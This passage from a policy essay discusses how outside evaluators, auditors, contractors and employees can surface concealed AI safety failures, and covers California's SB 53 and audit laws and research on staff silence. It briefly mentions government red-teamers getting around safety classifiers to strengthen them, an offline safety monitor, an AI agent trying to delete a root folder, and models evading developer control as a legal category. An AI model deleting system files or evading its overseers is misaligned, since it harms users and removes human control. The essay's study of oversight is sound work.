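METR took no payment for the investigation, which removes one pressure to report favourably, but it still needs AI companies to give it access for future investigations. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem among paid auditors, who may write overly positive reviews to keep a large client. The temptation may be greater for small firms, which can depend on one client for much of their income. Concern for their reputation gives auditors a reason to be accurate, since a favourable review is worth little if nobody trusts the reviewer.

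Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but object that the company decided who investigated and what they saw. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, and asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has. After the Uber crash, that agency could report that managers rarely checked footage of the test drivers. METR's agreement did not cover the equivalent question about OpenAI's staff.

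Cotra has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. Within days of the report, she also gave her opinions of the incident in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. So the investigators were able to comment publicly, even though OpenAI controlled which internal facts they could reveal.

The hardest case is an important discovery outside the agreed scope. Suppose one of the investigators had found a message showing that an employee asked to stop the test on June 27 and a manager refused. This would have been among the most important facts in the affair, but it would not have answered any of the seven questions, and OpenAI could have redacted it as non-public. The statement about redactions might not have helped either, because it covers only information important to the report's conclusions, and the report contains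 no conclusions about OpenAI's staff.

Before starting work, an evaluator should agree with the company on what it may report and to whom. The agreement could name an independent director whom the evaluator may tell about any serious danger, even one outside the scope of the evaluation. It could also let the evaluator say publicly that it has made such a report, without giving the details. That would protect trade secrets and still make it hard for the company to ignore the warning.

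#### Confidential access

Much outside testing depends on confidentiality. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that companies publish only summaries of how they use their models internally, and share sensitive details with regulators or third parties who sign non-disclosure agreements. It cites the example of Anthropic, which gave METR existing internal documents about the risks of its models and answered METR's questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, versions of their safety classifiers that the public cannot use. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

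Confidentiality works well when the company wants to fix the problem an evaluator has found. If the company does not want to fix it, the evaluator may be unable to warn the people exposed to the danger. A non-disclosure agreement therefore needs an exception that lets the evaluator tell a regulator, and preferably a board member too.

Homewood and colleagues describe options for how much a company could reveal about a review of whether it follows its own safety rules, from nothing to a detailed report. Under their least demanding approach, the company would only acknowledge that a review took place. This could mislead people, because a company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed. They also count attorney-client privilege as a benefit of hiring a law firm to do the review, although the company could use it to keep the findings from everyone else.

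### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had begun by the end of October.

An embedded evaluator is more likely to notice something nobody thought to put in the agreement, but more access does not give the evaluator a right to tell anyone about it. In OpenAI's pilot, for example, METR worked inside the company but said that OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share. Anthropic and OpenAI would make their promises much more valuable by giving embedded evaluators a written right to go to the board, and to a regulator if the board does not act.

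### What staff tell a reviewer

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to say. Homewood and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain why staff might hold back. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, or think that speaking up will change nothing. They may not know whether their confidentiality agreement allows them to answer. Some may also worry that an answer could make the company liable by showing that it knew about a danger.

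Homewood and colleagues also cite a study in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. They suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. An employee who reveals a serious flaw just before a launch may cost every colleague money.

Most of this research comes from other settings, and Homewood and colleagues did not test its findings at AI companies. They also cite some contrary evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. Employees may do this because an outsider seems safer than a boss, or because the outsider is the first person to ask.

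They suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may share. These are sensible, and clear instructions have become more urgent at OpenAI since it dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's review, in a dispute over how he had communicated with METR. They also suggest penalties for breaking safety rules, which seems riskier because someone who expects a penalty if the reviewer finds a breach has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

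A reviewer can check whether people are leaving things out by asking several of them about an incident the reviewer already knows of from the records. If people who must have known about it do not mention it, the reviewer should be cautious about what else they have left out.

### California's audit laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organizations", auditors with the expertise to assess risks from AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria, so it may not designate the first auditors for more than a year. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who should be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

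The laws changed as they moved through the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a new commission that would have set minimum and advanced safety standards, along with procedures for suspending auditors. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have let members of the public report auditor misconduct, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). By March 2026, the bill also barred auditors from conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405*.

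These rules mostly address whether people can trust the auditor. That is useful, but an honest, registered and independent auditor can still have no duty to tell the state about a danger. A ban on unauthorised disclosure could even make things worse if it does not say who can authorise disclosure. If only the company can, the auditor is in the same position as under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. California's agency could help by specifying, in any rules it has the power to make, when an auditor may report directly to the state.

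### What a financial auditor must do

Congress dealt with a similar problem in financial auditing in 1995, when it added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section sets out what the auditor of a listed company must do after finding signs that the company may have broken the law.

| Step | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts | None fixed |
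| 2 | The auditor tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential | As soon as practicable |
| 3 | If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management has not dealt with it properly, and this would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report, the auditor reports to the full board | As soon as practicable |
| 4 | The company notifies the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and sends the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day |
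| 5 | If the copy does not arrive, the auditor sends its own report to the SEC, even if it also resigns | One more business day |

The company gets the first chance to act and to tell the regulator. But it cannot end the matter by ignoring the auditor or driving the auditor to quit. The law also bars private lawsuits against the auditor over findings in its reports to the SEC under these rules. An auditor who reports can truthfully tell an angry client that the law required the report.

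A similar rule for AI auditors would work well in the case of the dead monitor. The auditor would tell the managers and a board committee that the test report was wrong. If the company still relied on that report to release the model, the directors would have one business day to inform the regulator. If they didn't, the auditor would have to.

Section 10A would rarely apply to such a case. It covers illegal acts found by the auditors of listed companies, and its later steps require a material effect on the accounts. A broken monitor may be dangerous without being illegal or costing the company anything. A law for AI would need a different trigger, such as a false statement in a safety report that the company relies on to release a model. Lawmakers would also have to draft it tightly, because financial auditors can avoid the later steps by deciding that management's response was good enough,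 and AI auditors who want to keep a client would be tempted to do the same.

### Contractors

METR could negotiate its terms, but most individual contractors have much less bargaining power. These contractors include data workers, who label examples or rate a model's answers, and freelance red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Many work through a supplier and sign confidentiality agreements with it. They may not know which product their work is for or whom to tell about a problem.

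Contractors can still be the first to notice a concealed safety failure. Suppose an AI company pays a supplier to sort a monitor's alarms, and a worker notices that none have arrived for hours. The worker cannot see the monitor's log, so the obvious person to tell is a supervisor at the supplier. But the supervisor may be judged on how quickly the team gets through its work, in which case an empty queue looks like good news. Under OpenAI's policy, contractors normally report suspected misconduct to their own employer first, so the warning may have to pass through the supplier before it reaches anyone who can check the monitor.

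Testing firms have better contacts, but they cannot control what happens to a report after they make it. After Irregular's notices in late July, for example, Meta went public within about two weeks, while Google waited until a newspaper asked in September. A testing contract could require the client to notify anyone whose systems a model has entered, and let the testing firm do so if the client has not within a few days.

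At Cruise, the contractor who photographed the blood trail had direct evidence of the dragging before an employee worked it out from the car's data. Someone told the contractor to keep the pictures out of the usual Slack channel. They went into a database, and possibly nobody looked at them there that day. The employee posted his finding in the incident's channel, and senior leaders were discussing it within hours.

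Keeping such pictures out of a busy channel was reasonable, but Cruise could have posted a sentence saying what they showed and assigned someone to look at them. Any company that takes evidence from contractors should do the same, and tell the contractor who reviewed it.

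## Research on why organisations do not know and why staff stay silent

A company may hold evidence of a failure in files that nobody opens, and people who do open them may keep quiet. Researchers have studied both problems among students, garment workers and listed companies, but none of the experiments described here took place in an AI company. The closest evidence is a set of interviews at IBM. The research is therefore more useful for identifying what to look for in an AI company than for predicting how often it happens there.

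### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people stay fair when they can avoid learning whom they hurt. One student in each pair, the "dictator", decided what both would earn. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other student $1. Option B paid each $5. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74 per cent gave up a dollar and chose B.

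Other dictators saw only their own earnings. They knew there was an even chance that the other student's amounts were swapped, which would make A better for both. They could click a button to find out for free. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent did not click. Among the dictators whose interests did conflict with the other student's, only 37 per cent chose B, half the share in the first group.

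Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. A dictator who hasn't clicked to reveal the other student's payoff can take the $6 and suppose that the other student probably did well too.

Some people may remain uninformed simply because clicking takes effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, made the effort equal by having dictators open one of two folders, whether they wanted the information or not. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. About half the dictators still chose not to know, and all of those took the larger payment. In the conflicting game, 22 per cent of dictators chose the fair option, against 78 per cent when they had no choice about knowing. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so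 each percentage represents only a few people, but the results point the same way as those of the original experiment.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. When people could easily get the information or avoid it, 40 per cent avoided it, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received it automatically. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that the share fell from 55 to 39 per cent.

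The researchers also checked whether people were avoiding the information on purpose. People who clicked to see the facts were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who received the facts without asking. If those who did not click were merely confused or inattentive, the two groups should have behaved alike. Clicking was therefore partly a sign of wanting to do right, which suggests that some of those who did not click wanted an excuse. The researchers could not rule out that others missed the button by accident.

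Even the dictators who wanted an excuse were probably not wilfully blind in the legal sense. An even chance of doing harm is hard to call the "high probability" that the US Supreme Court requires, and not pressing a button may not count as a deliberate action to avoid the truth.

#### How much the setting matters

The 40 per cent is an average over very different results. Grossman and Hua looked at 14 of the published studies and found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. Some experiments with Norwegian participants, and some involving donations or trust, found no effect. Nyborg's *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022), an entry in a public register of trials, records an attempt with 116 pairs that failed to reproduce the original result. The team reproduced it in a second attempt and reported the failure in an appendix to its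 paper. These studies fall far short of showing that 40 per cent of managers would rather not know.

Small changes in procedure have made large differences to how often people stay ignorant, which is encouraging for anyone designing a procedure. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when people had to actively choose whether to know, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Time pressure made ignorance more common. In one recent experiment, the share who stayed ignorant dropped by more than half when people decided about the information on one screen and about the money on the next, although an earlier comparison of the two layouts had found almost no difference.

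An AI company could apply this finding to its release approvals. If the approval form only links to the monitor's log, a busy manager can sign without opening it. If the form shows the hours when the monitor was off, just above the signature line, the manager would have to make an effort not to know. The report template that fills in "monitor: on" by default makes it easier not to know. Nobody has tested whether the effect carries over from five-dollar games to release decisions, but the change is so easy to make that a company hardly needs to wait for proof.

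#### What happens to the person who brings the news

In *Unwillingly Informed*, Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025) added a third participant who could give the dictator the information whether the dictator wanted it or not. Almost half of the dictators tried to avoid the information but received it anyway. Most of these then changed their choice to help the other student, even though it cost them money. Someone who avoids a fact may still act on it once they know it, so an engineer who shows the log to a reluctant manager may get a better response than they expect.

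People who deliver bad news can still be penalised for it. Most dictators in the experiment rewarded the informer when they had the chance, but those who had received unwelcome news were more likely to withhold the reward. Merely knowing that an informer was there did not make dictators more willing to look for the information themselves. Losing a small bonus from a stranger is a very mild form of retaliation, and a manager has many more ways to show displeasure.

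### How a whole organisation can miss what its members have seen

The dictators made their choices alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, used a mathematical model to work out when one person's denial encourages other people's. Several people work on a joint project and all receive the same good or bad news about it. Each then decides whether to carry on, which takes effort, or stop. What a member eventually gets, before the cost of effort, is

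payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, effort is 1 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, and α is the weight of the member's own effort. People in the model also enjoy or dread what they expect to happen, so bad news hurts them before anything has gone wrong. They can avoid this distress by ignoring or forgetting the news.

Suppose the bad news means that θ is −10, so carrying on does damage, and α is 0.2. If everyone else accepts the news and stops, a member who also stops gets 0 and has nothing to dread. If everyone else carries on, a member who stops still gets −8. A member who ignores the news and carries on too gets −10 and wastes the effort, but avoids a period of dreading a loss of 8 that they could not have prevented. If the dread is bad enough, denial becomes more comfortable than accepting the news. Denial is contagious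 in this case because other people's denial causes the dread. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. When the others' persistence does some good despite the bad news, their optimism makes the truth easier to accept, so denial tends to limit itself.

Leaders matter most in this model because their decisions affect subordinates more than subordinates' decisions affect them. An engineer who believes that a release is dangerous, and knows that the chief executive has dismissed the danger, has to live with the worry or talk themselves out of it. The model also gives a reason to protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because once it does, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brought it, even though they would all have agreed earlier that such people should be heard.

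A model like this shows that the mechanism is possible, not that it operates in any given company. Bénabou noted that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. He pointed to suggestive evidence from the American housing bubble, when managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely to buy a home at the peak than real estate lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers would have been unlikely to do that if they had secretly expected a crash.

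#### When damage becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the same result can occur without anyone fearing the truth, because people gradually stop seeing it as bad news.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint failed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected that hot gas would not damage these seals. When it damaged some on early flights, they investigated, calculated a margin of safety, and accepted the damage as a known risk. They did the same when later flights showed more damage. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and stresses that the people involved were mostly following the rules.

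On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because the forecast temperature was much lower than at any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' advice. According to Vaughan, the managers who did not pass it on believed they had settled the matter at the proper level and that the reporting rules did not require them to take it further.

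The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it could have been, because they compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, which included warm days as well as cold ones. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Uber made a similar mistake when it recorded a check on a test driver only if the driver had broken a rule.

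Vaughan studied a single disaster in depth, which can show how a mechanism works but not how often organisations normalise small faults and avoid disaster. Her account still suggests a different remedy from Bénabou's, because protecting dissenters does little good when nobody sees anything to dissent from. If a monitor has crashed for a few minutes in each of the last ten tests, a nine-hour outage may look like a longer version of a familiar fault. A company can guard against this by writing down, before the first test, how long a gap would invalidate the result, and by having someone outside the team check every test against that original limit.

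#### Interviews with developers of AI agents

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who were building AI agents for users. The developers prioritised risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption, or clients' needs. They were more hesitant about safeguards that conflicted with development schedules, made the product less valuable, or seemed outside their responsibilities. They also lacked reliable ways to tell whether the safeguards they had installed worked.

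This fits the idea that people can unintentionally overlook a danger because their job directs their attention elsewhere. For example, when one developer's agent tried to find and delete a root folder, the top level of a computer's file system, the cybersecurity team flagged it.

The interviews are weaker evidence about staff silence. Lee and colleagues did not ask how developers report a concealed failure. Everyone they interviewed had already done some work on the risks of agents, so these developers may have been more attentive to those risks than their coworkers. Some of the researchers worked for IBM at the time, which may have made participants more careful about what they said.

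### What people predict and what they do

Most people think they would speak up. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published an experiment that tested this belief with 149 students at a university in Amsterdam. A researcher told each student about a planned study of sensory deprivation and mentioned that an earlier version had caused panic and hallucinations. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement to persuade friends to take part, without mentioning these effects, and then left the room. The student could report the study anonymously to a research ethics committee, using the forms and box provided.

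The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students, who predicted what they would do themselves and what a typical student at their university would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for a typical student | What students actually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the statement | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse, but not report | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

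People's predictions about others were more realistic than their predictions about themselves, but still far too hopeful. The gap between predictions and behaviour is useful evidence because the students who faced the actual situation did not know it was a test. The gap also appeared without any threat of dismissal, since students had no salary or shares to lose by reporting.

An office differs from that room in other ways too. The students had only minutes to decide, nobody to ask, and a confident researcher who had just given them instructions. An employee has time to think and can consult a colleague, which might make reporting more likely, but usually has much more to lose. The 9.4 per cent is therefore no guide to how many engineers would report a broken monitor. The finding that people are poor at predicting their own courage should apply better to offices. If two thirds of a company's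 staff say they would report a safety problem, the company has learned very little about how many will. It would do better to ask whether they have seen a problem in the past six months, and what they did about it.

### Why more witnesses may not help

Each of the Amsterdam students was alone, but when many people know about a failure, each can leave the reporting to someone else. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in 1985.

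Suppose *n* people have seen the same failure. Everyone gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them reports it, and whoever reports it pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Let *q* be the chance that any one witness stays silent. A witness who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who stays silent gets *b* unless all the others are silent too, so their expected gain is *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If one choice were clearly better, everyone would make it, and then it would no longer be better. The stable point, if everyone behaves alike, is where the two are equal:

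*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*

The chance that nobody reports is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(nobody reports) = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If reporting costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, *c*/*b* is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
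| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

The chance of silence is almost five times as high with a hundred witnesses as with two, because each person relies more on the others. This chance never exceeds *c*/*b*, however many people know. Halving the cost of reporting would lower it to just under 10 per cent for a hundred witnesses.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The witnesses all have the same *b* and *c*, know how many others there are, and decide at the same moment without talking to one another. One report is enough, and a second adds nothing. Each witness also cares enough about the outcome to report if they were the only one. That last assumption often fails at work, where the people a failure endangers may be strangers and only the reporter suffers for reporting. If *c* is larger than *b* for everyone, nobody reports, however many witnesses there are.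 But colleagues who talk to one another can report together, which lowers the risk to each of them and makes the report harder to dismiss.

Experiments support only part of the theory. In 2017 Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported laboratory games with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer at all, but in the games they were less likely to. The researchers could explain this by adding some randomness to people's decisions, since a larger group has more people who might volunteer by chance. The formula therefore gives a reason not to assume that someone will speak up just because many people know, but it predicts poorly how often everyone will stay silent.

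The model also has a solution in which someone always reports. If everyone knows that one person is responsible for reporting, that person cannot expect anyone else to do it, and reports because *b* is larger than *c*. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but none of them was responsible for reporting it. A line at the top of an incident channel can fix this by naming who will tell the safety team, the board or the regulator, and by when. It should also name a deputy in case that person is ill or afraid to report.

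### Surveys that protect each answer

A company can also ask its staff directly, but someone who fears retaliation may not trust a promise of confidentiality. The survey software can instead record every "yes" as "yes" and also change a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Anyone whose record shows a "yes" can then plausibly say that the software put it there. The company can still estimate how common the problem is, because it knows what share of "no" answers the software changes on average.

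Suppose that 5 per cent of staff have seen a safety test reported as complete when a safeguard was off, and all of them say so. The software changes 20 per cent of the "no" answers. Of every 100 people, 5 truly answer "yes", and the software adds 19 more from the 95 who answered "no". The company sees 24 per cent. To recover the true figure, it subtracts the rate of changed answers and adjusts for the people whose answers the software could have changed:

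true share = (recorded share − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.05

Only 5 of the 24 recorded "yes" answers are real, so a manager who picks one of those 24 people has about a 21 per cent chance of finding someone who complained. This protects staff well but not perfectly, since the chance was only 5 per cent before the survey.

Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested the method on workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh, in research released in 2023. They surveyed workers by phone about harassment by managers, randomly assigning them to different versions of the survey. When asked in the ordinary way, about 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8 per cent sexual harassment. With randomly changed answers, the estimated rates were nearly four times as high. The rate for threatening behaviour, about a tenth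 of workers under ordinary questioning, rose by almost half. Building rapport with the workers first, or not asking which team they belonged to, made no significant difference.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could be fairly confident that the method caused the increase. They could not observe the harassment, so they had to assume that the higher figures were closer to the truth. That assumption is reasonable for harassment, because few people have a motive to invent it in a survey that cannot lead to action against a named person. Garment workers and engineers at an AI company differ a good deal, but both may fear a manager who can work out who complained.

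The method needs many respondents. With 1,000 staff, the estimate of 5 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. In a team of 20, the software would add about four false alarms on average, and could easily add two or six, so a single real "yes" could not be told apart from them. An AI company could use such a survey to learn whether its staff as a whole see unreported failures, but rarely to find out which team has them.

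The survey would also count the people who saw failures rather than the failures themselves. Fifty people who saw the same broken monitor would look like fifty problems, while a dangerous fault noticed by only one engineer would barely affect the result. Nobody could follow up an individual answer, since most of the recorded "yes" answers would be false. The survey is therefore a way to check whether other channels work. For example, the hotline isn't working if 5 per cent of staff have seen a failure and it has received no reports.

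### Hotlines in use

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch conducted the study of nearly two million internal reports that AIWI cites. They obtained the records from NAVEX, which now also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation. The companies with more reports had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

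These companies were not randomly assigned to have more reports, so Stubben and Welch could control only for differences they could measure, such as company size. The lawsuits also reflect only problems that became known outside the company. A company that learns of a problem early can fix it or conceal it more effectively, and either would reduce lawsuits. The figures are compatible with both explanations, but neither gives a board a reason to reward a manager for having no reports.

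In a study published in 2020, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of almost 250 companies by contacting them as someone with a concern might. Many responded well, but about a fifth had obstacles that would have hindered someone making a real report.

This design has an advantage over a review of written policies, such as the Future of Life Institute's, because Soltes saw what happened when somebody tried to make a report. But he tested only how hotlines received reports, and a company may still do nothing after its hotline answers promptly and politely. The companies he tested were also not AI developers, so the figure of a fifth is a reason to check AI hotlines, not an estimate of how many have faults.

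An AI company could repeat the test on itself quite cheaply, and its directors would learn more from a few tests a year than from an assurance that the channel exists. An internal auditor, or an outside firm hired by the board, could send the hotline an invented but realistic report that a monitor was off during a test, and record how long the report takes to reach someone who can open the log. The board should know about the exercise, and the people who handle reports should know that such exercises happen but not when. Whoever runs the exercise would have to stop it before anyone accused a real employee.

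### Protection and unfounded reports

Stronger protection should bring in more reports, but not all of them will be true. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might make an accusation so they can claim that any dismissal is retaliation. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider studied this problem in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played managers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Some employees were less productive, which gave their managers a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

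Protection made employees more willing to report. It also attracted unfounded reports from less productive employees who wanted to keep their jobs, so reports gave the prosecutor weaker evidence of wrongdoing by the manager. False reports take time to handle, and a recipient who expects many of them may also stop looking closely at the true ones.

In a laboratory, researchers know which accusations are true and can change the protection while keeping everything else the same. But the participants played for modest sums and had no colleagues, careers or reputations to consider, whereas someone who makes a false accusation at a real company may lose the trust of everyone they work with. The experiment therefore shows that protection can encourage unfounded reports, but gives little indication of how many an AI company should expect.

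Suppose that an AI company receives seven reports a year without protection, five of them true, and 30 with protection, ten of them true. With protection, the company learns of five more real failures, but the share of true reports falls from 71 to 33 per cent, and a manager might complain that most reports are now a waste of time. Whether the extra true reports are worth it depends on how much work it takes to check the ones that turn out to be false.

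Many safety reports are quick to check. It takes a few minutes with the log to settle a claim that a monitor was off for nine hours, while an accusation that a manager acted in bad faith may take weeks of interviews. A company can therefore give generous protection to people who report checkable facts, including those who turn out to be wrong. It should check the facts before considering the reporter's motives, because an employee about to be dismissed for poor work can still be right about the monitor.

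## What the law protects in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Most whistleblower laws protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for their report. The laws are much stricter about who makes the report, what it concerns and who receives it. An engineer who correctly reports a dangerous fault can still have no protection if the law doesn't cover their team or the person they told.

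The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that the laws for private companies mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. A warning that an AI model is dangerous often fits none of these categories. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, fills part of the gap.

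### Who is covered by SB 53, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. The engineer who found the dead monitor while looking into a billing error probably doesn't, unless looking after monitors is part of the job. Contractors, outside evaluators and directors who are not employees also fall outside the definition. The law does not mention former employees. An employee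 fired for reporting can still sue, but someone who first reports after leaving has a much weaker claim.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Limiting protection to safety staff mainly excludes people who come across a failure by accident, and they may be the only ones who see it. The arguments for the limit are that safety staff are better placed to judge a danger and that broad protection can attract unfounded reports, but the law already requires reasonable cause for a report, which should filter out most unfounded ones.

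A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count towards the billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

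- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second possible ground is that the developer has broken the transparency rules in another part of SB 53. These rules require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

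The second ground for protection under SB 53 has no threshold of deaths or damage. A large developer must follow its own framework, so breaking a company safety rule can also break state law, even if nobody was in danger. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, which is true only of the first ground.

A serious concern can still fall outside SB 53 because of its subject. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had opposed a product launch and warned about child safety. OpenAI said her objections played no part in its decision and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, a product's effects on children would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

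### Who can receive a protected report

A covered employee can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct it. They can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

The last category of internal recipient may leave out some compliance officers and internal auditors. Even with full power to investigate, they are not covered employees unless they are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A report to someone who isn't a covered employee may not be protected unless that person has authority over the reporter. A court might well read the law more generously, since it directs courts to construe the whole act liberally, but an employee can't be sure of that in advance.

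The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can send it reports of critical safety incidents. The law does not define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether the term includes a member of Congress. The list plainly does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the owner of a system that a model has broken into.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had warned colleagues and executives about opaque model designs. Those warnings could have been protected reports if the two researchers met the other conditions. Their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt could not have been protected, because he was an outsider without authority over them.

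SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have been unlawful to the extent that they prevented such reports. But the ban does not cover clauses that stop former staff from criticising the company in public.

The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal government body and a developer. A company that trains or runs models for a federal agency might therefore argue that a confidentiality term in the contract overrides the act's protection.

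### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must offer a reasonable process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

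OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, so the monthly update under California law is an improvement for reports the law covers. It is still slow for someone who sees a fault a week before a release. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, does not require an independent investigator, and gives the person who reported the concern no right of appeal.

The quarterly briefing may prove more valuable. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on executives to tell them whether safety reviews had taken place. Under this rule, directors of a large developer should see every report made through the channel, including those that managers thought trivial. But they will see only what the reporter and the investigator wrote, and a company could satisfy the rule by giving them reports that nobody reads.

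Employees can use SB 53's reporting channel if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a danger or violation. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion may therefore be entitled to use the channel but have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

### Proving retaliation

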